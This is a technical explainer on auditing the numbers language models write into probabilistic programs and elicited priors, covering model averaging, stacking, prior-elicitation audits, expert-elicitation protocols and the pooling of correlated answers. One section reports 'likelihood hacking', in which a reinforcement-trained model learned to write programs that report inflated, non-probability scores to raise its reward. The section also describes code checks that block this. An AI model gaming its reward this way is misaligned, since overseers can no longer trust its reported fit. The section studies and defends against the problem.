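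The injury example fails this check if it is meant to describe a whole tournament. Its numbers together imply that 32.5% of the simulated athletes lose, but in one-against-one contests without draws, exactly half of the athletes in each round lose. Finding this error requires no injury records. The numbers can only describe someone who is better than most opponents. For an average athlete, the healthy loss rate has to rise from 30% to 48.4%, which lowers the probability of injury after three losses from 50% to 19%.

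The 2023 tug-of-war program has a smaller fault. Its bell curve for strength gives about one athlete in 160 a negative value, which means the athlete helps the other team. The same curve makes an athlete at the 90th percentile 3.1 times as strong as one at the 10th, and a coach could judge whether real athletes differ that much.

The check works best on absurd numbers and poorly on wrong numbers that seem plausible. In a tournament with twelve chances to pull a muscle, lowering the probability each time from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the chance of at least one pulled muscle from 46% to 11%. Most people would find either percentage believable, so choosing between the two probabilities requires data on how often players pull muscles.

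### Weighting programs by what they predicted

Conditioning can't change a constant, but an overseer can write several programs with different constants and weight each by its marginal likelihood, which is the probability the program assigned to the observed data. Statisticians call this *Bayesian model averaging*.

Suppose one program has an injury rate of 0.01 and another 0.20, and the overseer considers them equally plausible at first. The athlete then loses three matches. The probability of these losses was 3.2% under the low-rate program and 12.4% under the high-rate program, so the programs' weights become 20% and 80%. Their posterior probabilities of injury are 16.1% and 82.6%, and the weighted average is 69%.

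The losses have moved weight towards the higher rate, but the score doesn't show why a program did well. A third program could leave out injuries and give the athlete an even chance in every match. It would give three losses a probability of 12.5%, slightly more than the high-rate program does. If the overseer added it to the list with the same starting weight, the averaged probability of injury would drop from 69% to 38%, so the answer depends on which programs are on the list.

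### Large Language Bayes

A language model can write the list. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, has a model write many programs from one informal description, runs each on the user's data and averages the answers. The weight of program n is

wₙ = p(data | program n) / Σₖ p(data | program k)

In theory, the weight should also include how likely the language model was to write that program. The procedure doesn't need to calculate this, because programs the model is more likely to write already appear more often in the sample.

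Domke used Llama-3.3-70B to write 1,024 Stan programs for most problems. The prompt included a description of the data but not the values. All the problems and data sets were new, so the model could not have memorized a standard solution.

In one problem, a user has recorded rain for 22 days and wants a forecast for the next. It rained on eight of those days, including the last three. Programs that treated the days as independent put the chance of rain near 36%, while others assumed that weather tends to persist and gave about 67%. An equal average of all the programs gave 57.3%. The weighted average gave 79.3%, nearly all of it from one program in which the weather depended on several previous days. That program explained the 22 days best, but the test doesn't show whether 79% was a good forecast for the 23rd.

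Another problem gave three descriptions of a coin that had landed heads 14 times in 20 tosses. In one, the user was almost certain that it was a standard coin fresh from the mint; in another, the user had glanced at it and thought it looked standard; in the third, the user could see that it was bent. The answers differed in the way these descriptions suggest, as they should when data are scarce. But this also means that after 20 tosses the answers still depended a good deal on the priors that the language model wrote.

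The benefit of weighting varied by problem. In a problem about the density of gold along a rod, with 150 observations, weighting was clearly better than equal averaging, although barely 1% of the model's programs ran. In problems about opinion polls and city temperatures, Domke found no obvious advantage.

The method can only select among values that the language model wrote, which is its main weakness for supplied numbers. If all 1,024 programs contain an injury rate of 0.05, no weighting will change it. The score also applies to a program as a whole, so a program with a good structure can get a high weight even if it contains a bad number.

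### When one program takes all the weight

In the polling problem, a single program received essentially all the weight. This happens easily because each program's score is multiplied by the probability it gives to each observation. If one program gives every observation a probability 1.5 times as high as another does, it ends up with over 3,300 times the weight after 20 independent observations. That is reasonable if one of the programs is true, but if all of them are wrong, the least wrong one still gets nearly all the weight, and the average no longer shows how much the programs differ.

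Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, measured how marginal likelihood distributes weight among programs on three tasks. For each task, a language model wrote 250 programs to predict the yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods or wildfires, using data from 20 counties. Marginal likelihood put at least 99.8% of the weight on one program in each task.

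They compared this with *stacking*, which leaves out one observation at a time and chooses the weights that best predict the missing ones. Stacking divided the weight mainly between two programs in each task and predicted ten new counties about as well as marginal likelihood did. In the hurricane task, the program that received all the weight under marginal likelihood was not among the three programs that stacking weighted most heavily. A weight of 100% is therefore weak evidence that a program's numbers are right.

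The score can also depend on how the language model wrote the code. Computing a marginal likelihood exactly is usually too hard, so Large Language Bayes uses an estimate that is too low on average, by an amount that varies from program to program. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (Xu, 2026) tested a textbook model of results from eight schools, written in two ways. One version draws each school's effect from a bell curve with the required mean and spread. The other draws from a standard bell curve, then scales and shifts the result. The versions are mathematically equivalent, but the published procedure gave one 1.9 times the weight of the other. With 64 groups instead of eight, the ratio was 8.9.

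For comparison, suppose no one is injured in a tournament with twelve chances of injury. This favours a rate of 0.01 over 0.05 by a factor of only 1.6, so a habit of coding style could outweigh the evidence from a whole tournament. Xu found such habits in 360 programs from six language models, where the share using the first version ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. Small sports programs can avoid the problem, because rejection sampling estimates the marginal likelihood directly.

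### Rewriting programs that fail

A system can also repair one program instead of averaging many. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) does this with small open models of up to eight billion parameters. While the language model writes, the system rejects any statement that breaks the rules of the programming language or of probability, such as a negative variance or a probability above 1. It then runs the program on the data and computes seven diagnostics. If fewer than five pass, the language model writes a new prior or likelihood and the system tries again. Among the programs that pass, the system keeps the one that best predicts observations left out of the fit.

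On five data sets, Kanda and colleagues report that the resulting programs often matched or beat those from much larger models, including OpenAI's o3. This result is useful to anyone who needs working programs. However, five of the diagnostics measure whether the sampler explored the posterior properly, and the other two check whether the prediction score's approximation is reliable and whether its value is finite, so none of them tests the supplied numbers.

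An injury rate of 0.05 would pass all seven checks whether the true rate was 0.05 or 0.001, as long as the sampler ran smoothly. Only the final step, which selects a candidate by predictive accuracy, favours better numbers, and it needs enough observations to tell the candidates apart. When the system requests a new prior, the same language model generates the new numbers, with the same tendencies.

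### An audit of regression priors

*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on combining a language model's numbers with data. Zou and Liu asked language models for priors on regression coefficients, which are effect sizes like the injury multiplier. For each feature, such as the size of a house, the model gave a central value, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason. They then fitted the regression to as few as 20 cases and measured its error on new ones.

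They compared the results with *classical* priors, which are centred on zero and so assume no effect until the data show one. Some had a fixed width, and others had a width set from the data. Earlier tests often compared against only a fixed, vague prior, which is easier to beat.

One benchmark used 1,434 house sales in New York City from May and June 2026. These sales took place after the language model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized them, although it could have learned that larger houses cost more. Two benchmarks used house prices in California, one with the real prices and one with outcomes simulated from known coefficients. The fourth used medical records of diabetes patients. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied the priors for the New York benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.7 supplied them for the other three.

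The table gives the root-mean-square error with 20 training cases, averaged over 100 random selections.

| Benchmark | Best classical prior | Language model's prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California, simulated outcomes | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California, real prices | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

Zou and Liu count New York as the one clear success, the next two as marginal, and the last as harmful. The advantage in New York shrank to 2.2% with 50 sales and had disappeared by 100.

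The errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, so always guessing the average would score about 1. With 20 sales, even the successful New York prior did no better than that. But it brought the estimated coefficients about 25% closer to those from the full data, which matters more than prediction error to an overseer who wants the coefficients.

The harm in California came from a few extreme houses. On test houses within the range of the training data, the language model's prior had a slightly lower error than the best classical prior (0.686 compared with 0.705). An overseer who looked only at the average error would reject numbers that were useful for most houses.

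Much of the models' error arose because they tended to report how the outcome varies with one feature alone, whereas a regression coefficient measures that feature's effect with the others held fixed. A program about athletes could contain the same mistake. If 0.7 describes how hard injured athletes pull in general, it already reflects the reduced effort of some of them. A program that also lowers an injured athlete's effort would count that reduction twice.

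### Letting the data decide how far to trust a number

The models' stated ranges were unreliable in this audit too. Depending on the benchmark, between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients fell within the 95% ranges. Zou and Liu therefore tried a method that keeps the model's central values, m, and ignores its ranges. It gives every coefficient a bell curve around the model's value with the same variance, τ², and chooses the τ² that maximises the marginal likelihood of the data. At that point,

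1/τ² = γ / ‖b − m‖²

Here b is the estimate after combining m with the data, and ‖b − m‖² is the sum of the squared differences between them. The quantity γ is roughly the number of coefficients determined by the data rather than by the prior. Both b and γ depend on τ², so a computer repeats the calculation until τ² settles. The larger τ² is, the further the final estimates can move from the language model's values.

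When the features are uncorrelated, the formula is simpler:

τ² = (average squared gap between the data's estimates and m) − σ²/n

The last term is the noise variance divided by the number of cases, which is the squared gap expected from chance alone. If the result is negative, τ² is set to zero. Suppose σ² is 1 and there are 20 cases, so chance accounts for 0.05. If the average squared gap is 0.05, τ² is zero and the model's values don't change. If the gap is 0.30, τ² is 0.25, and each estimate moves five sixths of the way from the model's value to the value estimated from the data.

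Zou and Liu tested what happens when the language model is wrong by drawing six coefficients at random before asking it for priors. They scored predictions by log loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happened. With 20 cases, log loss was 0.095 higher with the language model's prior than with a classical prior with a variance of 1. Using the data to set τ² reduced this gap to 0.023.

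The classical prior was close to ideal in this test, because the true coefficients came from a bell curve around zero with a variance of 0.36. Against a wider classical prior with a variance of 4, the method did no harm, so the four-fold figure applies only to the comparison with a variance of 1. The protection also reduced accuracy on the three benchmarks where the language model's values helped. Using the model's own ranges there gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower.

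A third option mixes the language model's prior with a classical one and weights each by its marginal likelihood, as Large Language Bayes does with programs. This cut the harm to 0.010. The language model's prior still received about 54% of the weight, although its coefficients were unrelated to the true ones, because samples of 20 to 50 cases were too small to rule it out.

Zou and Liu also ran an external test on 18 further problems. They wrote the rule for selecting data sets before retrieving any, so they couldn't pick favourable ones. With 20 cases, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's values reduced the error on six problems by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and increased the error on four by 8.8% to 57%. Two of those four used artificial data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were made, so no reader of the descriptions could have done well.

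The test included a simple rule that accepted the language model's values if they were closer than zero to a preliminary estimate from the data. On a data set about air quality, the rule accepted the values every time, and the error rose by 17.5%. Using the data to choose τ² limited the increase to 4.3%. Across all the external comparisons, the mixture was at most 7.5% worse than the best option, while the rule was up to 13.9% worse. An overseer with data is safer giving a doubtful number partial weight than accepting or rejecting it outright.

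### Scores that stop being probabilities

These methods use marginal likelihood to measure fit, which becomes risky when a language model learns to write programs that score well on it. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The reward was the logarithm of the marginal likelihood that each program reported for three yes-or-no observations. Within the first few steps of both training runs, the model found ways to raise the reward without fitting the data better.

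The flaw is that a program in a general-purpose language can report a score that isn't a probability. If Z(y) is the score that a program reports for possible data y, an honest program satisfies

∫ Z(y) dy = 1

The integral runs over every data set that could have occurred. For three coin tosses, it is a sum over eight possible results. A program for a fair coin gives each result a probability of 1/8, so the total is 1. A program that assigned 1/2 to each result would have a total of 4. It would score four times as high as the fair-coin program whatever happened, without predicting anything. Karwowski and colleagues say a program exhibits *likelihood hacking* if the total differs from 1 for at least one setting of its inputs.

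Computing this total is rarely practical, so they restrict the language instead. They define a set of rules for writing programs and prove that every program that follows them meets the condition. Software can check whether a program follows the rules by reading its code before anyone runs it. They built such checks for two common languages, Stan and PyMC. The PyMC version rejected all 20 examples of the exploits they had found and accepted one honest program, which is too few to show how often the check would reject good ones. Some of the forbidden constructions also have legitimate uses.

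Large Language Bayes doesn't train its model on the score, so there is less pressure to exploit it. But a model can still break the condition by accident. Because the weighting favours programs with the highest scores, one faulty program among a thousand could determine the whole answer.

A program can also meet the condition with worthless numbers. In the sports stories, the language model reads the results before it writes the program, so it could write one in which Kay is certain to beat Avery. This program gives the actual result a probability of 1 and every other result 0. The total is 1 and the score is the highest possible, but the program contains no information about how strong Kay is. Testing it on new matches would expose the mistake, but a short story has too few matches to set any aside for testing.

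### One story is a very small data set

In Kay's story, the 0.7 multiplier applies only to matches after the injury, and the evidence is the match against Avery, in which Kay pulled the muscle. If an overseer replaces 0.7 with a range, conditioning on that match therefore leaves the range unchanged.

A later match result would help only a little. With the strengths from the 2023 program and full effort on both sides, an injured athlete beats a random opponent 27% of the time if the multiplier is 0.7 and 43% of the time if it is 0.9. A loss therefore raises the odds of 0.7 over 0.9 by a factor of only 1.27. To reach odds of 20 to 1 between the two values, an overseer would typically need one match result from each of about 57 injured athletes.

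The injury rate is also hard to estimate. If no injuries occur, it takes 73 chances of injury to favour a rate of 0.01 over 0.05 by 20 to 1, or about six tournaments with four athletes and three matches each. The overseer also can't treat Kay's injury as a random observation, because a volunteer added it to change a prediction. Stories mention injuries because they matter to the plot, so a rate estimated from stories would be far too high.

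*Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) shows what can happen with this little data. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed priors for the number of dark matter clumps in galaxies that bend the light of objects behind them. The system compared the proposals by marginal likelihood, using simulated images with a true average of 35 clumps. With four images, one run estimated 4 clumps, with a standard deviation of 2. With 20 images and the same settings, the estimate was 36, with a standard deviation of 10.

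Most of the clumps were too small to show up in the images, so proposals with very different numbers of clumps fitted four images about equally well. Marginal likelihood then favoured the narrowest prior, which happened to predict few clumps. The estimate from four images was therefore wrong, and its stated uncertainty was too small to warn an overseer. Mishra-Sharma recommends treating an estimate that stays close to its prior as a sign that more data are needed.

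An overseer could collect more data by combining many stories, but the Model Synthesis Architecture writes a new program for each one, so a correction to one program doesn't carry over to the next. Someone would have to keep a shared table of values, update it as results came in, and make new programs use it. This could work for numbers that recur, such as how often athletes get hurt, but it would do little for a number that may come up only once, such as the effect of a pulled shoulder on the next tug-of-war match. For a single story, most numbers stay as the language model wrote them.

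## Elicitation protocols: hiding names, asking again and pooling answers

An overseer who has no data for a number can still change how they ask for it. In the sports programs, the language model writes 0.05 or 0.7 once, in the middle of its code, and nobody asks again. Statisticians take much more care when they ask human experts for numbers, and some of their methods also work on a language model.

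### How statisticians question human experts

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of documents and software for turning experts' knowledge into probability distributions. In *Expert elicitation*, Oakley names two difficulties: getting experts to consider their uncertainty without too much or too little confidence, and building a whole distribution from a few simple judgements.

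In the main SHELF protocol, each expert first answers alone, for example by the quartile method. To describe an injury rate, the expert names a value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, then splits the range on each side into two equally likely parts. The experts then discuss their answers with a facilitator. Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, describes the aim as a consensus, but the experts needn't all hold the same opinion. O'Hagan (2023), in *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF*, explains that the group's distribution represents the view of a rational impartial observer who has heard the whole discussion.

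Roger Cooke's classical model replaces the discussion with a test. For each quantity, every expert gives the values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Some of the quantities are *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Over 20 seed questions, about one true value should fall in a well-calibrated expert's lowest interval, nine in each of the middle two, and one in the highest.

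An expert with exactly this pattern gets a calibration score of 1. An expert with five true values in each interval gets about 0.0001, which is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, drops anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and averages the remaining experts' distributions, using the products as weights. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance, which is on SHELF's reading list, describes both methods.

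| Step | Problem it guards against | Use with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Review the evidence before giving numbers | Experts rely on whichever case comes to mind | The sports system already writes its background knowledge first, but from memory |
| Give plausible limits before a central value | Ranges stay too close to a first guess | Easy to put in a prompt, though the answer format made little difference in Renda and colleagues' tests |
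| Answer alone before the discussion | Everyone follows the first or most senior speaker | Separate conversations prevent this, but the answers still come from the same training |
| Discuss as a group | One expert knows something the others don't | Copies of one model have the same knowledge |
| Answer seed questions | Confident experts with poor judgement get too much weight | Works in the same way |

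SHELF also works with a single expert after small changes, so an overseer could take one language model through most of these steps. O'Hagan's *SHELF* presents the extension method as new in version 4. In this method, an expert judges one quantity for given values of another, such as how much an injury matters if one athlete in five has one. This would help with a problem in the injury example, where the worst corner combined very common injuries with very severe ones.

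Seed questions carry over best to language models, because scoring an answer doesn't require knowing how the model produced it. The conformal correction described earlier resembles Cooke's method, but it widens a model's ranges after a poor test, whereas Cooke's method lowers the expert's weight. Most of the models in that test had 95% ranges that missed the truth more than half the time, so Cooke's cutoff might leave no models to average.

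For the shoulder injury, an overseer could ask the model seed questions about injury rates that sports physicians have already measured. But the model may have memorized these rates, which is less likely with a human expert. The overseer could instead use figures that appeared after the model's training data ended, as Zou and Liu did with the New York house sales.

### Hiding the names

Other checks need no known answers. The simplest is to remove the meaning from the question and see whether the number changes.

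In their audit of regression priors, Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as `feature_1` and the description of the data with an uninformative sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 then gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every answer, which is the neutral prior a statistician might use without any information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave means of zero or close to it on all 28 problems. The values both models had given for house size or blood pressure therefore depended on the meaning of those words.

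Zou and Liu then told Gemini that it could not use zero. Its answers now depended on each coefficient's position in the list. The first coefficient was positive in every draw, the second was negative in 94%, the third was positive in 95%, and the fourth was negative in 83%. The sizes started at about 0.20 and shrank down the list. The signs matched the truth 52% of the time, about as often as random guesses would.

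A language model writing the sports programs is in much the same position, because it can't leave a number out and the code has no standard way to mark a value as a placeholder. The Gemini result shows that a model with no relevant information may still produce varied numbers that look carefully chosen.

Even with real names, the numbers were coarse. About 306 elicitations contained only 28 distinct values, and 98% of the models' central values were multiples of 0.05. A rate of 0.05 and a multiplier of 0.7 both fit this pattern. Rounding alone isn't a serious fault in a multiplier, but nearly all the plausible rates for a rare event lie between 0 and 0.05, and rounding to multiples of 0.05 excludes them.

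An overseer could run the same check on Kay's story by replacing the pulled muscle with "event A" and asking for its rate and its effect on pulling strength. If the model still wrote 0.05 and 0.7, those values would not depend on the event being a pulled muscle. The overseer would also have to remove the worked examples from the prompt, or at least hide the names in them, because the model could otherwise copy their numbers.

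### Attaching the wrong descriptions

A model might give a neutral answer to `feature_1` simply because the label looks like a placeholder. Zou and Liu therefore also tested Gemini with meaningful descriptions in the wrong places. For the New York sales, they gave the columns neutral names and shuffled the descriptions so that every column had another column's description. They then compared the new central values with the original ones in two ways:

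D = (correlation when matched by description) − (correlation when matched by column)

If the model had ignored the descriptions, D would have been as likely to be negative as positive. It was positive in all 20 shuffles, which would happen by chance about once in a million tries. The resulting priors were also further from the true coefficients, with the distance rising from 0.45 to 1.09, and they gave a prediction error 10% higher than a neutral prior did.

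In another test, Zou and Liu kept the real column names and shuffled only the one-line descriptions on all 28 problems, and the result was nearly the opposite. On 17 problems the prior hardly changed, with a median correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new values. When a column's name and description disagreed, Gemini mostly used the name. For a data set on building energy use, whose columns are named X1 to X8, it used the wrong descriptions instead. The worst of these priors increased the prediction error by 53% compared with a neutral one.

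The two tests together suggest that an overseer who changes what a supplied number describes has to change every mention of it before asking again. Its meaning appears in the story, the model's prose, the comment above the line and the variable's name. If the overseer changes only the comment from "pulled shoulder" to "torn shoulder" and gets 0.7 again, this doesn't show that the model ignores how bad an injury is, because it may have relied on the variable name `pulled_shoulder`.

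Swapping descriptions can also fail to test the size of an effect. Suppose an overseer swaps the descriptions of the shoulder injury and the energy drink, and the multipliers 0.7 and 1.3 swap as well. This shows that the model's multipliers have the right direction, but not that they have the right size, because a model that used 30% for every effect would also pass.

A number can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose a model wrote 0.05 for a pulled muscle because its training text was full of dramatic injuries, and the true rate was one in a thousand. Either hiding the name or giving a wrong description would change the answer, so the number would pass both checks despite being fifty times too high.

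Zou and Liu came closer to testing accuracy with three problems whose answers follow from a formula, such as the drop in pressure along a pipe. The prompt gave the setting and the range of each variable but not the formula. The correct coefficients depended on those ranges and appeared in no published text, so the model couldn't have memorized them. Gemini gave the coefficient of every relevant variable the right sign and set those of irrelevant variables to exactly zero, but the sizes of the nonzero coefficients were inaccurate. Models also did best on the direction of effects in the heart disease and concrete results.

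### Asking the same question again

People often check a doubtful answer by asking for it again. If the errors were independent, averaging 20 answers would cut the typical error to less than a quarter of a single answer's. For each of three problems, Zou and Liu asked Gemini the same question 20 times and measured how far the average answer was from the true coefficients.

| Problem | Distance with 1 answer | Distance with 20 answers |
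|---|---|---|
| California house prices, simulated outcomes | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random coefficients | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than a single answer, because each answer contained nearly the same errors. Zou and Liu compared the errors by correlating them across coefficients. A correlation near 1 means that two answers are too high or too low for the same features. The correlation averaged 0.93 to 0.99 over all draws and was 0.92 to 0.99 across rewordings of the prompt. Between the models from Anthropic and Google, it ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, so asking another company's model helped very little.

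We can work out how little such answers add. If K answers have errors of equal variance s², and any two of the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

s² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

With K = 20 and ρ = 0.95, the variance is about 0.95s², compared with 0.05s² for independent answers. The 20 answers are worth about 1.05 independent ones. Adding more answers barely helps, because the variance can't fall below ρs².

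Two models can make similar mistakes even when one is more accurate. On the simulated California prices, a newer Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was about 40% closer to the true coefficients than Claude Opus 4.7, but the correlation between their errors was 0.96.

For the simulated California prices, the models tended to report each feature's effect without holding the other features fixed, and this accounted for 97% of the squared distance from the truth. Removing this pattern mathematically lowered the correlations between the models' errors from at least 0.96 to between 0.09 and 0.78. An overseer can't remove it just by prompting, though. It barely changed when Zou and Liu gave Gemini all the correlations between the features and told it to hold the other features fixed. For the problem with random coefficients, the errors stayed highly correlated even after the mathematical correction,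 so the models must share other biases too.

These measurements rely heavily on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that gives coarse answers, and nobody has yet compared several leading models in this way. They also concern regression coefficients, not injury rates. But if three models all write 0.05 for a pulled muscle, an overseer shouldn't count that as three pieces of evidence, because they may agree only because they learned from similar text.

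### Why multiplying answers makes them confidently wrong

The damage from shared errors depends on how the overseer combines the answers. One standard method multiplies the distributions, as Bayesian updating does with separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians call the result a *logarithmic pool*, and some systems combine the priors of several language-model agents this way.

Suppose each answer is a bell curve with mean mₖ and the same variance s². Its density at x is proportional to exp(−(x − mₖ)²/2s²). Multiplying K such densities adds their exponents, and the sum simplifies to

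−K(x − m̄)²/2s² + a constant

where m̄ is the average of the means. The product is therefore a bell curve with mean m̄ and variance s²/K. If the errors are independent, this is exactly the right answer, since K independent measurements really do pin down a quantity K times as precisely.

If every mean also contains the same bias b, the average of the means approaches the truth plus b as the overseer collects more answers. The stated variance still shrinks as 1/K, because the calculation cannot detect the bias.

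For example, assume that a pulled shoulder leaves an athlete with 85% of full strength, and that a model answers 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10 each time. The last column of the table is for the earlier contest between an injured athlete whose full strength is 70 and an opponent who pulls 50. The injured athlete wins if the multiplier is above 0.714, so at the assumed true value of 0.85 the athlete is certain to win.

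| Answers multiplied | Standard deviation | 95% range | Distance to the truth, in standard deviations | Chance that the injured athlete wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 1.5 | 44% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 3 | 39% |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.66 to 0.74 | 6.7 | 26% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 15 | 8% |

With one answer, the range includes the true value and the contest looks close. After 100 answers, the program gives the wrong winner a 92% probability, although the overseer has learned nothing new about shoulders. The range excludes the true value once K exceeds (1.96s/b)², which is 1.7 here, so two answers are enough to exclude it.

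Zou and Liu found the same collapse with real answers. For diabetes, the 90% ranges contained 76% of the true coefficients with one answer and 10% with 20 pooled answers. For the simulated California prices, the share fell from 42% to zero.

Averaging the distributions is safer than multiplying them. The variance of the average is the mean of the stated variances plus the variance of their means, so it doesn't shrink just because the overseer asks again. In the example, averaging 100 identical answers would leave the standard deviation at 0.10. Cooke's method also averages, but it pools answers from human experts, and the usual reason to doubt their independence is that they went to the same universities and read the same papers.

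Multiplying answers can sometimes improve prediction. With 20 training cases from the real California housing data, multiplying both models' answers gave a prediction error of 1.09, compared with 1.73 for the best classical prior. The advantage came from a few extreme test cases. On ordinary cases, the multiplied prior did worse than Claude's averaged prior. The multiplied prior's 90% ranges for the coefficients also contained the true values only 40% of the time.

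A more elaborate method gives each model its own unknown bias and estimates how much the models differ, so that repeated answers from one model don't count as new evidence. But if all the models share a bias, their answers still agree and look exactly as they would if the true value were different. Zou and Liu point out that no way of combining the answers can separate the two cases. To do that, an overseer needs information from outside the models, such as data or seed questions.

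### A mixture over rephrased prompts

Averaging is the method in Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, which they developed for medical predictions with few labelled cases. They had a language model rephrase two parts of the prompt ten times each, which gave 100 combinations. For every combination, the model proposed a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for each coefficient. The prior for a coefficient θ is the mixture

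p(θ) = Σₖ πₖ N(θ | μₖ, σₖ²)

where the weights πₖ are random and add up to 1. If the prompts produce different answers, the mixture is wide or has several peaks, so an overseer can see how much the number depends on wording.

The most convincing test used private data from a dementia care study, which the language models could not have memorized. The task was to detect urinary tract infections from home sensors, with 371 labelled days from 78 people. With the elicited priors, the predictive model reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with a neutral prior.

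However, the neutral prior was a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Zou and Liu found that classical priors fitted to the data are harder to beat. They also tried the same method with 20 rephrased prompts and three answers to each. The averaged centre was slightly closer to the truth than the original prompt's for diabetes, but further away for the New York sales and the simulated California prices. The mixture avoids false confidence, but it can't correct an error that every wording produces.

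Capstick and colleagues also showed how a human expert can help without giving any numbers. Their prompt told the model that people with an infection wake more often at night, use the bathroom more and tend to have had infections before, and the priors for these three features moved in the positive direction. An overseer who knew that most pulled muscles at amateur competitions are mild could likewise add that to the prompt.

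### Stated numbers and implied numbers

A language model's predictions can also imply a number that the model hasn't stated. Suppose an overseer describes an injured athlete of strength 70 and asks who would win against opponents of various strengths. If the model gives even odds against an opponent of strength 60, its predictions imply that the injury multiplies the athlete's strength by 60/70, or about 0.86. If the same model wrote 0.7 for this multiplier in a program, the program would conflict with its predictions.

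Capstick and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI chat model. They gave it feature values for invented patients, asked it to predict the outcomes without seeing any data, and fitted a straight-line model to the predictions. They repeated this with different patients and prompts to get a distribution of implied coefficients. They then compared that distribution with the stated prior using the energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 1.

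| Task | Difference between stated and implied priors |
|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |

The model's stated priors differed from those implied by its predictions in all five tasks, and the implied coefficients were often centred near zero. The stated prior may misrepresent the model's knowledge, or the model may not use all of its knowledge when it predicts. Capstick and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, since coefficients centred on zero reflect hardly any knowledge. That is plausible, and the accuracy of the stated priors supports it. But the test used one old model, so it can't show how often current models have the same mismatch.

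An overseer learns more from a contradiction than from agreement. If a model gives 0.7 but its predictions imply 0.86, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Agreement at 0.7 would show that the model is consistent, but the same false assumption about shoulders could have produced both numbers.

### Many small questions

Another approach is to ask for more numbers than a program needs and find the distribution that fits them best. *Let's Think Var-by-Var* (Xia, Lu and Eisner, 2024) uses it for questions such as how much an Airbnb with at least two beds costs in Newark. The language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists a few relevant variables and chooses pairs that affect each other. It then answers a separate question about each variable and pair, such as how prices are distributed for a given number of beds.

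The answers usually don't fit together exactly. The method therefore looks for a distribution p over all the variables that minimises

−H(p) + Σᵢ wᵢ (bᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here bᵢ is the model's answer to question i, pᵢ is the corresponding probability under p, and wᵢ is the question's weight. H(p) is the entropy of p, which is larger when p is more evenly spread, so the first term discourages p from being more concentrated than the answers support.

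Xia and colleagues ask about conditional probabilities in the world rather than a model's parameters, because the right value of a parameter changes when someone adds another variable. This is sensible, since language models asked for regression coefficients gave answers to a simpler question than the one the regression required.

They compared the results with real survey data and with direct answers from the same model, averaged over a similar number of calls. They measured differences using *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

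| Data | Direct answers | Var-by-Var |
|---|---|---|
| American Time Use Survey | 0.094 | 0.099 |
| Airbnb listings | 0.204 | 0.203 |
| World Values Survey | 0.166 | 0.163 |

The extra work made practically no difference. Xia and colleagues suggest that the questions were too easy, because the model could already answer them directly. The method should help only when a model can't answer a question directly but can supply other facts that together imply the answer. Replacing some of the chosen variables with random ones also made no significant difference, which suggests that the variables the language model chose weren't especially useful.

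### Coherent and wrong

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if a single distribution could contain them all. Suppose a model gives the three numbers from the injury example, a 5% injury rate and loss probabilities of 80% for injured athletes and 30% for uninjured ones, and separately estimates that athletes lose 40% of their matches. These answers are incoherent because the first three imply that athletes lose 32.5% of their matches.

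Minimising the squared changes, with equal weights and no entropy term, gives the following compromise.

| Quantity | Model's answer | After reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 5% | 6.7% |
| Chance of losing if injured | 80% | 80.2% |
| Chance of losing if healthy | 30% | 33.3% |
| Chance of losing overall | 40% | 36.4% |

The new numbers are consistent with each other, but they aren't all more accurate. An average athlete loses half the time, so the model's 40% was the closest of its answers to a known fact, and reconciliation moved it further from 50%. The chance of losing if healthy moved in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. If the overseer knew the 50% and gave it a very large weight, reconciliation would adjust the other numbers to fit it.

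The compromise also gives too little weight to changes in the injury rate. A change from 5% to 6.7% raises the rate by a third but produces only a tiny squared error. For rare events, an overseer should measure changes in log-odds instead.

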